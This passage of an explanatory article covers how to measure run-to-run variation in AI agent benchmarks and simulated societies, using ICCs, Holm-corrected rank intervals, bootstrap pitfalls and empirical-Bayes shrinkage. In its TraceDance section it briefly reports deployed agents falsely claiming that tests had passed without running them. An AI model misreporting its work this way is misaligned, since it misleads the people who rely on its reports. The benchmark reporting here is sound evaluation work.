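| GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 (5 and 10) | $61,700 | 4% | under 0.1% |
| Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash (3 and 4) | $38,300 | 19% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol (1 and 2) | $19,600 | 41% | 30% |
| Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 (7 and 8) | $900 | 49% | 48% |

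Five runs almost completely settle the order of models whose scores are far apart, but barely help to order models whose scores are close. A ranking can therefore correlate highly with its repeat overall even when the order of several neighbouring models is close to random.

The experiment provides limited evidence about simulated societies because each run has only one language model, which trades among scripted sellers. Agents from different models therefore never provoke or calm one another, and such interaction can increase or reduce variation.

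The other limit is that all 150 runs share one world seed. A model that happens to suit this particular market does well in all ten of its runs, and that advantage appears in the analysis as a lasting difference between models. Pan and colleagues state that their reliability figures apply only to this shared world, and that testing other markets would require several seeds. An ICC across many markets could well be lower.

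### Agents that answer questions alone

Several studies have measured the same effect on benchmarks, where one agent works through a list of tasks. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that require combining facts from several passages. The agent could search for titles, retrieve a text and submit an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 81.5% correctly, GPT-5 79.6%, Llama 3.1 70B 73.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 72.2%.

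To imitate an evaluation with a single run, Mehta picked one of the ten runs at random for each question and model, then ranked the four models. In 10,000 repetitions, 29.3% of the rankings differed from the order based on all the runs. Most of the changes probably came from swaps within the two close pairs, which were 1.9 and 1.5 points apart, since second and third place were 5.9 points apart. If each close pair swapped independently in 16% of the repetitions, those swaps alone would change about 29% of the rankings.

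The figure's narrow interval, 28.4% to 30.1%, is about what the randomness of 10,000 draws would give. The interval doesn't account for the possibility that other questions would give different gaps, or that the ten-run order is itself wrong. The percentage also counts any difference in the list of four, so it isn't comparable with the 28% calculated above for Business Arena, which is a share of pairs.

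A sampling setting can hide run-to-run variation. In Mehta's experiment, Gemini 3 Pro at first produced identical sequences of actions in more than 99% of runs, although the temperature was 0.7. After Mehta changed a second sampling setting, the model averaged 3.2 different sequences per ten runs.

Error bars are usually calculated by treating an agent's attempt at each task as the toss of a weighted coin, where the weight depends on the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Buran and Čadek let the weight itself vary. This allows for overdispersion, meaning more variation than coin tosses would produce. It fitted the results much better on both of their benchmarks, a mathematics competition and a set of long tasks with software tools.

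Buran and Čadek found that standard methods substantially underestimate uncertainty, yet the rankings of agents stayed stable, with a correlation of at least 0.995. Both can be true because allowing for extra variation mainly widens the error bars and barely changes the scores. As a result, fewer agents are clearly separated from their neighbours in the ranking, even though the order stays nearly the same.

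ICCs in different papers can measure different things. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, by Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, reports ICCs of 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining documents, and 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test of general assistants, mostly from 64 trials per question. These ICCs compare questions within one model, so a high value means that the model reliably gets some questions right and others wrong. They don't measure how well the benchmark separates models, so we can't compare them with the 0.626 from Business Arena.

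Their results are still a useful warning about estimating reliability from a few runs. On the hardest level of GAIA, the ICC for GPT-4o was 0.428 with two trials per question and fell steadily to 0.304 with 64. Part of the fall probably comes from their formula, which uses the variance of the question averages without subtracting the chance variation that remains in them. Leaving it in makes the agent look more consistent than it is, especially when there are few trials.

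### When repeats agree

Some evaluations have found very little variation. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 258 tasks in which an agent must act on photographs and screenshots sent by a simulated user. They repeated the whole evaluation three times for two of the models. The standard deviation of the success rate was 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6, and the repeats changed no ranks.

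This is good evidence that models separated by the larger gaps would keep their order in a new run. Both repeated models scored 41.5% in the main results, and the nearest scores above and below, 48.1% and 36.4%, were several standard deviations away. The repeats are weaker evidence for first place, where Claude 4.5 Opus scored 48.8%, only 0.7 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. If each of those two scores has a standard deviation of about one point between runs, a new run of both models would reverse their order about three times in ten. GPT-5.4 and Kimi 2.6 tied, so there was no order between them for a repeat to confirm.

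Three repeats also give only a very rough estimate of a standard deviation. Under the usual assumptions, the 95% interval runs from about half the estimate to about six times the estimate. For example, when Ma and colleagues reran only the AI judge on saved logs from Kimi 2.6, the standard deviation was 0.79 points. This was larger than the 0.70 for complete repeats, even though a complete repeat includes a fresh judgement.

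*AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar stability on a much larger benchmark of 2,460 tasks. The tasks test whether an agent acts in line with an assigned personality, for instance by ordering a meal without meat when playing a vegan. They take four forms, which are surveys, chats, websites and desktop programs. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna three times on every task. Sol led by 8.9 to 20.8 points and was ahead in all 12 comparisons, while standard deviations across runs were at most 2.0 points within each form.

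Some gaps are much smaller on the full leaderboard of 20 entries, which uses a single run per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash leads with 84.7%, followed by Opus 5.5 with 82.9% and Gemini 3.7 Flash with 82.7%. Based on the repeated runs of the GPT-6 pair, the standard deviation of an overall score is about half a percentage point. If the top models vary by the same amount, the leader would almost always stay first in a new run, but second and third place would swap nearly 40% of the time.

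As on SWE-Bench-Verified, single tasks were less predictable than the overall scores. Two runs of the same GPT-6 model gave the same verdict on a task only 74% to 92% of the time, depending on the model and the form. *GISclaw* (2026), a study of agents that analyse maps and geographical data, reports a more extreme case. On one task, predicting where mineral deposits lie, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 1, 3 and 5 out of 5 in three runs, while every other strong model scored 5 each time. An evaluator who ran only that task, and only once, could have ranked DeepSeek-V3.2 below all the other strong models or tied with them.

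Repeating the scoring alone can change the order of closely ranked models. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), AI judges scored ten models repeatedly. Across ten re-runs with the main judge, the top one, top three and top five models stayed the same, but one pair in the middle of the table swapped places in four re-runs. With some of the other judges, the top three or top five also changed, but the leader never did. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) similarly concludes that close ranks on public leaderboards often don't justify naming a winner between two systems.

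### Groups of agents

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) is the closest parallel to a simulated town run on a single model. In it, ten agents running on the same model play a 20-round game. Each agent has tasks that require information held by others. Agents can request information and send it to each other, and there is no penalty for sending it. Every agent is instructed to maximise the group's total revenue. Scripted agents that always ask, share and submit complete about 204 tasks, which serves as the optimum.

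Yadav and colleagues ran eight models five times each. The table shows the average number of tasks completed, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Tasks completed | Share of optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 ± 2.9 | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 ± 9.6 | 65% |
| o3-mini | 102.8 ± 17.3 | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 ± 8.7 | 46% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 ± 8.6 | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 ± 7.3 | 30% |
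| o3 | 34.4 ± 2.6 | 17% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 ± 1.6 | 6% |

o3 did far worse than o3-mini, although it is the more capable model. Luck is very unlikely to explain the gap of 68 tasks, which is several times the run-to-run spread of either model. The order of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 is much less certain. Their intervals overlap, and one new run of each would have roughly a 30% chance of reversing their order.

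The published averages and intervals imply a single-run ICC of about 0.96 to 0.98, depending on how Yadav and colleagues calculated the intervals. This is far above the 0.626 in Business Arena, so interaction between agents doesn't necessarily make a ranking unstable. The wide spread in scores probably helps, since the models range from 6% to 79% of the optimum, which makes σ²_b very large. It probably also helps that a bad round does limited damage to later ones, because an agent that ignores a request delays a task but doesn't kill anyone or empty an account. A town with theft and permanent deaths may behave more like the marketplace, where early losses restrict what a model can do afterwards.

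Few multi-agent studies have enough runs for calculations like these. Two other studies have more typical numbers of runs. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) compares three sets of rules for a group of agents, using five seeds for each. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) covers group discussions, debates and Werewolf, a game in which some players hide their roles. Most of its experiments use five seeds, but some use eight or 24.

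| Study | What the runs compare | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|
| Akkil and colleagues | Five towns with different models | 1 published, "several" made |
| Yadav and colleagues | Eight models in groups of ten agents | 5 |
| *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* | Three sets of rules | 5 |
| *Social Networks of LLM Agents* | Conditions in group discussions and games | 5, 8 or 24 |
| Pan and colleagues | 15 models, each among scripted sellers | 10 |
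| Ye and colleagues | Formats of instructions and profiles | 30 |
| Tomašević and colleagues | One simulated forum | 30 |

The figures include different sources of variation. In *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, a new seed also draws new tasks, a new distribution of facts and a new network or game, so the spread between seeds reflects differences between scenarios as well as chance within a single scenario. In Business Arena, all the runs share one market.

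Five runs can show a consistent order and still fail a conventional statistical test. In the governance study, the three sets of rules came out in the same order on every seed for all five measures. On most of the measures, every run under the strictest rules beat every run under the loosest. If the rules made no difference, the chance of two groups of five runs separating this completely, in either direction, would be 2 in 252, or 0.0079. The study made 15 comparisons, and the standard correction multiplies the probability by that number, which gives about 0.12, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

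## How can uncertainty about scores be turned into a range of ranks?

People ranked schools, hospitals and fertility clinics long before they ranked language models. In 1996 the statisticians Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter proposed a way to attach an interval to each institution's rank, and in 1998 Clare Marshall and Spiegelhalter applied it to fertility clinics. Both papers stressed how uncertain ranks are, according to *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet, 2018). Twenty years later, published tables still rarely included such intervals.

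The hospital data in the same paper show how uncertain ranks can be. Al Mohamad and colleagues ranked 61 Dutch hospitals by deaths within 30 days of surgery for abdominal aneurysms, after adjusting for how ill the patients were beforehand. Each hospital had at least 54 patients. A rank interval is the range of places that an institution or model could truly hold, given the uncertainty in the scores. For nearly every hospital, it ran from about first place to about last. Even the more powerful version of the method could establish a difference for only about 1% of the pairs of hospitals.

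The researchers conclude that the hospitals hardly differ in mortality. The data are consistent with this, but deaths are rare and the average hospital had about 150 patients, so the method could also have missed moderate differences. It did detect differences when they compared the same hospitals by the type of surgery performed, separating 36% of the pairs and leaving only seven hospitals that could have ranked first.

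Some AI leaderboards now publish rank intervals, and these can be just as wide. Arena is a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard had a rank interval from 1 to 29 in October 2026. The intervals for the top five models covered 27 places on average.

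### Why overlapping score intervals do not settle ranks

Many tables give a confidence interval for each score. Two scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, so the common practice of treating overlap as a tie is too strict. Suppose two independent scores have the same standard error, SE. Their 95% intervals overlap until the scores are 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 SE apart. But the standard error of the difference is √2 × SE, because the two errors partly cancel, so the difference is significant at the 5% level from 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 SE. Scores between 2.77 and 3.92 SE apart therefore differ significantly although their intervals overlap.

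In Business Arena, for example, the simulated marketplace with ten runs per model, the interval for Opus 4.6 is about $70,300 to $115,800 and the interval for GLM 5.2 is about $33,600 to $77,900. These intervals overlap by more than $7,000, but the 95% interval for the difference between the two models is about $7,900 to $66,800, which excludes zero.

Testing many pairs of models can produce false differences. Business Arena's 15 models form 105 pairs. If all the models had the same expected score, a researcher who tested every pair at the usual 5% level would still find about five statistically significant differences on average.

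A model's rank depends only on which models score higher, so it is determined by the signs of the differences between its score and the other models' scores. A tiny change in one score can flip a sign and swap two models' ranks. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) therefore build rank intervals from the pairwise differences in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*. They warn that rank ranges derived from a separate interval for each score can be too wide or too narrow.

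### From tests of pairs to a range of places

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, describe a standard three-step construction: test, correct and count.

To find the range of ranks for model A, a researcher first runs two tests against every other model B, one for evidence that A is better than B and one for evidence that B is better than A. Each test yields a p-value. For the claim that A is better, this is the probability that A would lead by at least as much as it did if the two models were equal. A small p-value is evidence for the claim.

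The researcher then corrects for the number of tests. Holm's procedure, published in 1979, sorts the p-values of K tests from smallest to largest. For an overall error rate α, it compares the smallest with α / K, the next with α / (K − 1), and so on. It accepts each claim whose p-value is below its threshold until it reaches one that isn't. That claim and all later ones count as not shown.

Holm's procedure limits the chance of accepting any false claim to α. Suppose that m of the K claims are false. When the procedure reaches the first false claim, at least m claims remain to be tested, including that one, so the threshold is at most α / m. The chance that any of the m false claims has a p-value that small is at most m × α / m, or α. The tests don't need to be independent, which matters because all the tests for model A use the same runs of A.

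Finally, the researcher counts. With M models in the table and place 1 as the best:

best possible place = 1 + number of models shown to be better

worst possible place = M − number of models shown to be worse

If all the accepted claims are true, A's true place must lie in this range. Every model that the tests found to be better than A is then truly better, so A can't be higher than the first formula allows. The same reasoning applies to the worst place.

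The interval widens when the data are poor. A model with no accepted claims in either direction gets the full range from 1 to M, which means the data are insufficient to narrow its rank.

### Eight models from Business Arena

The eight models in the lower part of the Business Arena table can illustrate the calculation. Their mean final net worth ranges from $93,100 for Opus 4.6 to $20,900 for MiniMax M2.5. Places 1 to 8 below refer only to this group. The calculation requires only each model's mean and standard deviation over ten runs, which Pan and colleagues published.

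Some models' results vary much more than others', so the suitable test is Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume equal variances. Let v₁ = s₁² / n₁ and v₂ = s₂² / n₂ be the squared standard errors of the two means. The test statistic is

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(v₁ + v₂)

and the p-value comes from a t-distribution with

(v₁ + v₂)² / [ v₁² / (n₁ − 1) + v₂² / (n₂ − 1) ]

degrees of freedom, a number that sets how heavy the tails of the distribution are. For Opus 4.6 and GLM 5.2, the lead is $37,300 and the standard error of the difference is about $14,000. This gives t = 2.66 with 18 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.0079.

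A 95% rank interval allows a total error of 5%. Half of that is for claims that Opus 4.6 is better and half is for claims that it is worse, so α is 0.025 in each direction. The table lists the seven tests of whether Opus 4.6 is better, in Holm's order.

| Opus 4.6 compared with | Lead | p-value | Holm's threshold | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | $72,200 | 0.00002 | 0.0036 | yes |
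| MiniMax M3 | $50,000 | 0.0019 | 0.0042 | yes |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $45,100 | 0.0024 | 0.0050 | yes |
| Kimi K2.6 | $40,500 | 0.0035 | 0.0063 | yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $52,300 | 0.0047 | 0.0083 | yes |
| GLM 5.2 | $37,300 | 0.0079 | 0.0125 | yes |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | $3,600 | 0.43 | 0.025 | no |

Opus 4.6 is better than six models, so its worst possible place is 8 − 6 = 2. No model is better than it, so its best possible place is 1. Its lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro is the second largest in the table but has only the fifth-smallest p-value, because DeepSeek V4 Pro's results vary a lot from run to run.

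The tests show that two models, Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.8 Max, are better than MiniMax M2.5. The procedure stops at the next candidate, GLM 5.2, because its p-value of 0.0082 is above the threshold of 0.005. The interval for MiniMax M2.5's rank is 3 to 8. The next table gives the results for all eight models, with a stricter correction in the last column.

| Model | Mean | Interval if only this model is of interest | Interval valid for all eight at once |
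|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $93,100 | 1–2 | 1–7 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | $89,400 | 1–7 | 1–8 |
| GLM 5.2 | $55,700 | 1–8 | 1–8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $52,500 | 2–8 | 1–8 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $48,000 | 2–8 | 1–8 |
| MiniMax M3 | $43,100 | 2–8 | 1–8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $40,800 | 1–8 | 1–8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | $20,900 | 3–8 | 2–8 |

Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.8 Max have almost the same mean but very different intervals. Qwen 3.8 Max's standard deviation is $51,000, against $31,800 for Opus 4.6, so its rank is much less certain. Kimi K2.6's p-value against Opus 4.6 is 0.00352, just under the threshold of 0.00357, so a slightly worse run by Opus 4.6 could have changed Kimi K2.6's interval to 1–8. The t-test also assumes that the means are normally distributed, which is only approximately true with ten runs.

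### One chosen model or the whole table

The intervals in the third column have marginal coverage: if a reader picks one model before seeing the results, that model's interval has at least a 95% chance of containing its true rank. The intervals in the last column have simultaneous coverage, which means there is at least a 95% chance that all eight contain their models' true ranks.

Marginal intervals in the same table can be inconsistent with each other. The interval for Opus 4.6 relies on the claim that it is better than GLM 5.2, yet GLM 5.2's own interval includes first place. Both intervals use the same p-value of 0.0079 but compare it with different thresholds. For Opus 4.6, it is the sixth smallest p-value and falls below the threshold of 0.0125. For GLM 5.2, it is the smallest of the seven p-values for models that might be better, and it is above the stricter threshold of 0.0036.

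The chance that a table contains at least one wrong interval also grows with the number of intervals. If each of 15 marginal intervals had a 5% chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong interval would be 54%.

For simultaneous coverage, the researcher puts the tests for all pairs into one Holm procedure. Eight models need 8 × 7 = 56 tests, so the first threshold is 0.05 / 56, or about 0.0009. The p-value for Opus 4.6's lead over MiniMax M2.5 is well below this. The next-smallest p-value, 0.0011 for Qwen 3.8 Max's lead over MiniMax M2.5, is slightly above its threshold of 0.00091, so the procedure stops there. Ten runs per model therefore establish the order of only one of the 28 pairs.

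A published league table needs simultaneous intervals because its readers choose which models to look at, usually the top ones, after seeing the results. Neuhof and Benjamini explain that simultaneous intervals, unlike marginal ones, remain valid whichever models a reader picks. Marginal intervals are enough for a company that wants to know its own model's rank, or for a regulator who named a model in advance.

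The choice of interval matters for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came first among the 15 models in the full Business Arena table. If someone had picked it out before the experiment, the marginal interval would be appropriate. By that method it is clearly better than 11 models, so its interval is 1 to 4. Readers who look at Gemini 3.1 Pro because it came first need the simultaneous interval, which requires 210 tests for the full table. It is then clearly better than only six models, and the interval widens to 1 to 9.

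These wide rank intervals are compatible with the split-half analysis, where the same three models led both halves in 98.7% of the splits. That analysis repeatedly divides the same 150 runs, so it measures how consistent those runs are with one another. They could all share some luck that a new set of runs would not repeat. Simultaneous intervals are also cautious by design and often wider than necessary, so an interval of 1 to 9 doesn't mean that ninth place is likely.

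Like the ICC, all these intervals apply only to one simulated market. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) also constructs intervals that predict a model's rank on a new task, which is a different problem.

### Why resampling can give intervals that are too narrow

The bootstrap is a popular shortcut that requires almost no theory. A researcher with ten runs per model randomly draws ten from each model's runs, allowing repeats, and ranks the models by their new averages. After repeating this several thousand times, the researcher drops the highest 2.5% and lowest 2.5% of each model's ranks and reports the range of the rest as its rank interval. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter used a method of this kind.

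The bootstrap works well when the models are far apart but fails when several are tied. Neuhof and Benjamini tested it on simulated scores for 10 or 30 models whose true ranks they knew, with target coverage between 90% and 98%. The bootstrap intervals covered the true ranks 98.4% of the time without ties, but 66.1% of the time with ties. Intervals based on tests of pairs of models covered the true ranks 98.4% of the time even with ties.

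The bootstrap can produce rank intervals that are too narrow because it imitates the noise around the observed scores but treats the gaps between those scores as real. If ten models have exactly the same tendency, any of them could come first or last, so a correct interval for each is 1 to 10. Suppose one of them comes first because of lucky runs. The bootstrap draws new samples from those same runs, so the model stays near the top in almost every repetition, and its interval might be 1 to 5.

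Exact ties may be rare, but near ties cause the same trouble. If ten models differ by tiny amounts, their observed order has almost nothing to do with their true order. The model ranked first could easily be the true number eight, and a bootstrap interval of 1 to 5 would miss its true rank. Near ties are likely among AI models, since many tables include several versions of one model or several models with similar training.

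When every interval in a table has to be right, the chance of an error grows quickly with the size of the table. Al Mohamad and colleagues tested a 2014 method that extends Goldstein and Spiegelhalter's approach to whole tables. They drew true scores that differed by about half as much as the noise and aimed to have all the intervals right in 90% of simulations. All the intervals were right in 47% of simulations with 10 institutions, 3% with 30 and none with 50. Even when the true scores differed by twice as much as the noise, the figures were 81%, 26% and 7%.

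The paper's own method, which compares all pairs with a test that the statistician John Tukey devised, reached at least 99.6% in every case, but its intervals were wider. With 10 institutions and small true differences, they spanned 99% of the full range on average, against 79% for the older method. The data here contain very little information about the order, so the wider intervals are the accurate ones, although they are nearly useless.

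### Differences too small to matter

With enough runs, tests can detect trivial differences, and each model gets a single rank. Suppose one model averages 200.0 crimes in a simulated town and another averages 200.5. After enough runs, the tests would reliably rank the first model higher, although a difference of half a crime is too small to make it meaningfully safer.

An indifference margin deals with this. It is the smallest difference that would matter in practice, usually written δ. The tests then ask whether one model is better than another by more than δ, and the statistic becomes

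t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂ − δ) / √(v₁ + v₂).

The correction and the counting stay the same, but a model now lowers another model's rank only if the first is better by an amount that matters.

The margin can widen an interval considerably. Suppose that differences of up to $10,000, an eighth of the starting capital, don't matter in Business Arena. In the group of eight, Opus 4.6 is then clearly better than only MiniMax M2.5, and its marginal interval widens from 1–2 to 1–7. The interval for MiniMax M2.5 stays at 3–8 because its two largest deficits are still clearly larger than $10,000.

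Researchers should fix the margin before they see the data, so that they can't try several values and keep the one that puts a favoured model on top. If they have no basis for choosing a margin in advance, Neuhof and Benjamini recommend setting it with one part of the data and testing with another. Even with a margin, a wide rank interval doesn't prove that two models are practically equal, because having too few runs also widens the interval.

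### How the choice of unit changes the intervals

The tests also depend on the unit of analysis. Neuhof and Benjamini show this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They used 15 models' answers to 100 questions per subject, each asked in 100 different wordings, for a total of 570,000 answers per model.

All the models answered the same questions, so a paired test is possible. For each unit, the researcher calculates the difference d between two models' scores and then

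t = d̄ / (s_d / √n),

where d̄ is the average difference, s_d is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of units. Neuhof and Benjamini kept the data and d̄ the same and changed only the unit.

| Unit | Number of units | Rank intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 570,000 | one exact place per model |
| Wording, averaged over all subjects | 100 | almost the same |
| Subject, averaged over questions and wordings | 57 | many overlap |

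With subjects as units, three different models could be in fourth place. The rank intervals are wider for subjects than for wordings because the gap between two models varies much more across subjects. The smaller number of subjects doesn't explain the difference, since the intervals stayed narrow when the researchers used only 57 of the 100 wordings.

The choice of unit determines what the intervals describe. With single answers as units, the intervals apply only to this particular set of questions. With wordings as units, they describe how the models would rank on the same subjects with the questions rephrased. With subjects as units, they describe how the models would rank across similar subjects, including ones not in the test. Most leaderboard readers probably want this last ranking, which is also the least certain.

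An indifference margin of two percentage points made the rank ranges overlap for all three units. Many of the exact ranks in the middle of the table had therefore depended on score differences of less than two points.

In a simulated town, rank intervals apply to new runs only if the unit of analysis is the run. Treating each action as a unit would make the intervals misleadingly narrow, like those based on 570,000 answers.

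### Groups instead of an order

Rank intervals often divide a table into groups. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini used Arena votes to calculate marginal intervals for 45 models, each with more than 2,000 comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro was alone in first place. The next seven models all had intervals between 2 and 8, so they formed a group with no clear order. About half of the intervals matched the ranges that Arena publishes, and most of the others were wider.

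Models don't always fall into clean groups. From place 9 to place 40 in the same table, the intervals overlap in one long chain. The model in tenth place could be anywhere from 9 to 18, and the one in eighteenth place anywhere from 10 to 23. Some pairs far apart in the chain have a clear order, but there is no place to draw a line between neighbours. Avelar Menendez and colleagues call this a partial order and recommend reporting it instead of forcing the models into a complete list.

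A recent test of agents' behaviour divides more neatly into separate parts. For *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 252,557 logs of deployed agents for moments when an agent did something undesirable, such as claiming that tests had passed without running them. They gave nine models the log up to that moment and asked each for the next step. Three AI judges scored the responses. This produced 107 small benchmarks: 102 test a single kind of behaviour and five test two kinds together. They calculated the rank intervals from 5,000 bootstrap samples of these benchmarks.

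| Model | Pass rate | 95% interval for the pass rate | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.5% | 28.7–38.2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.3% | 24.8–34.0 | 2–4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28.6% | 24.2–33.2 | 2–5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.5% | 24.3–32.8 | 2–5 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 27.2% | 23.4–31.1 | 2–5 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 23.5% | 19.5–27.7 | 6–9 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 23.3% | 19.3–27.7 | 6–9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 23.3% | 19.2–27.8 | 6–9 |
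| Qwen3.7-Max | 22.9% | 19.1–26.9 | 6–9 |

The nine models can be ranked from 1 to 9 by pass rate, but their rank intervals separate them only into a leader and two groups of four. Min and colleagues found no significant difference between adjacent models within either group.

The intervals for the pass rates of the top two models overlap by more than five points, yet Claude Opus 4.8 is clearly ahead. Its lead is 4.2 points, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 6.6. All nine models faced the same benchmarks, and a hard benchmark lowers everyone's score. If ρ is the correlation between two models' errors, the standard error of their difference is

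√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ × SE₁ × SE₂).

The published intervals imply a correlation of about 0.86 between the score estimates of the top two models. This correlation reduces the standard error of the difference between their scores to 1.25 points, from about 3.4 if the estimates were uncorrelated.

Because these rank intervals come from a bootstrap, they may be too narrow where models are nearly tied. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's interval of 2–4 excludes fifth place, although its pass rate is only 2.1 points above GPT-5.6-Sol's. The intervals are also not corrected for the 36 pairs in the table. A rough calculation from the published differences suggests that Claude Opus 4.8's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro would remain significant under Holm's procedure for the whole table, with a p-value of about 0.0004 against a threshold of at least 0.0007. By the same calculation, GPT-5.6-Sol's 3.7-point lead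 over Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, which separates the two groups of four, would not remain significant, with a p-value of about 0.004.

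## Should extreme scores be pulled toward the average before ranking?

A rank interval shows how uncertain a model's place is but doesn't change its score. The highest and lowest scores in a noisy table tend to be exaggerated, because the models in first and last place probably got there partly through good or bad luck. Statisticians call the exaggeration at the top the winner's curse.

Suppose the two invented models from earlier, which averaged 200 and 180 crimes over five runs each, can produce only the outcomes of those runs, all equally likely. An evaluator runs each model once and calls the one with fewer crimes safer. Over the 25 possible pairings, the winning score averages 141 crimes and the losing score 239. The second model averages 134 crimes when it wins, although its true mean is 180, and the first averages 150 instead of 200. A single run is an unbiased estimate of a model's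 mean, but the winner's score is too low on average because a model is more likely to win when its run happens to have few crimes.

The more models are compared, the further apart chance pushes the highest and lowest scores. Suppose five models would each average 200 crimes per run over many runs, with a standard deviation of 95. If each model is run only once, the lowest count will average about 90 and the highest about 310.

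Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the winner's curse on SWE-Bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 software repairs. Two of the 173 entries shared the lead with 79.2%, and they estimate that this score is 0.9 points too high. During 2025 the top score rose 13 times, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Their estimate covers luck in the choice of tasks, but luck in the runs also inflates the top score.

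They also used half of a benchmark's tasks to pick the leader and the other half to score it again. Across 14 benchmarks, the leader's original score was off by 2.38 points on average, and their correction reduced this to 0.73. Evaluators of a simulated town can similarly run the winner again and report only the new runs, which weren't used to choose it.

### How far a score should move

Shrinkage moves every noisy score toward the average of all models. The usual version is called empirical Bayes, because the analyst uses the data to estimate what a typical model is like before judging any particular one. It starts from a model with two levels:

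θ ~ N(μ, τ²)

x̄ | θ ~ N(θ, σ²/n)

In the first line, the models' true tendencies θ follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance τ². In the second, the average x̄ of a model's n runs varies by luck around its own θ, with variance σ²/n. The ICC uses the same two variances, τ² between models and σ² from run to run.

An analyst who has seen x̄ has two pieces of information about θ, the model's own average and the average of all models. Bayes' rule weights each by its precision, which is one divided by its variance:

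estimate = [ (n/σ²) × x̄ + (1/τ²) × μ ] / [ n/σ² + 1/τ² ]

Multiplying the top and bottom by τ²σ²/n and rearranging gives

estimate = μ + R × (x̄ − μ), where R = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

R is the reliability of an n-run average, written earlier as ICC(k). In Business Arena, the simulated marketplace, the single-run ICC is 0.626, so a one-run score should move about 37% of the way to the overall mean, a five-run average 11% and a ten-run average 6%. The overall mean is about $94,300, so a model that earned $200,000 in its only run would get a shrunken score of about $160,500. If $200,000 were its average over ten runs, the shrunken score would be about $194,100.

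The formula doesn't depend on the bell curves. Hull and Kolesár (2026) explain in their review of these methods, *Shrink Responsibly*, that if the means and variances are right, no other linear formula has a smaller average squared error. When all models are equally noisy, shrinkage reduces the error by the same percentages as above, 37% with one run and 6% with ten. Shrinkage therefore helps most when there are few runs, but someone with only one run per model can't estimate σ² and so can't calculate R.

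### Counts such as crimes

The normal model fits crime counts poorly, because they can't fall below zero and often bunch near it. For counts, statisticians often use a gamma-Poisson model. A model with a rate of λ crimes per run produces y crimes in n runs, where y follows a Poisson distribution with mean nλ. The rates of different models follow a gamma distribution with mean m and variance m/r. The estimate of a model's rate is then

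(y + r × m) / (n + r).

Pulling a model's score toward the average has the same effect as adding r imaginary runs at the average rate. If the average model commits 20 crimes per run and r is 2, a model with no crimes in three runs gets an estimate of (0 + 40) / (3 + 2), or 8 crimes per run. The estimate is below average because the model committed no crimes, but it stays above zero because three runs aren't enough to show that the model's rate is zero.

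The n can also be a number of days, which allows for runs of different lengths. In Emergence World's single published run of each town, the Grok town had 183 crimes in about four days and the Gemini town had 683 in 15, so both averaged about 46 per day.

The gamma-Poisson formula assumes that the variance of a model's count equals its mean, but crimes in a town set off other crimes, which raises the variance. The first invented model has a mean of 200 crimes and a variance of 8,950, about 45 times the Poisson variance. If the standard deviation between models is 100 crimes, the gamma-Poisson formula moves a one-run score only 2% of the way to the average. The normal formula, with the actual run-to-run variance, moves it 47%. Anyone who uses the gamma-Poisson formula for simulated towns should first check how much the counts vary between runs.

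### When the order changes

If every model has the same number of runs and the same run-to-run variance, R is the same for all of them, so every score moves the same fraction of the way to the mean. The gaps shrink but the order stays the same. Van Houwelingen, Brand and Louis (2020) point out in *Empirical Bayes Methods for Monitoring Health Care Quality* that the ranking is also just as uncertain as before.

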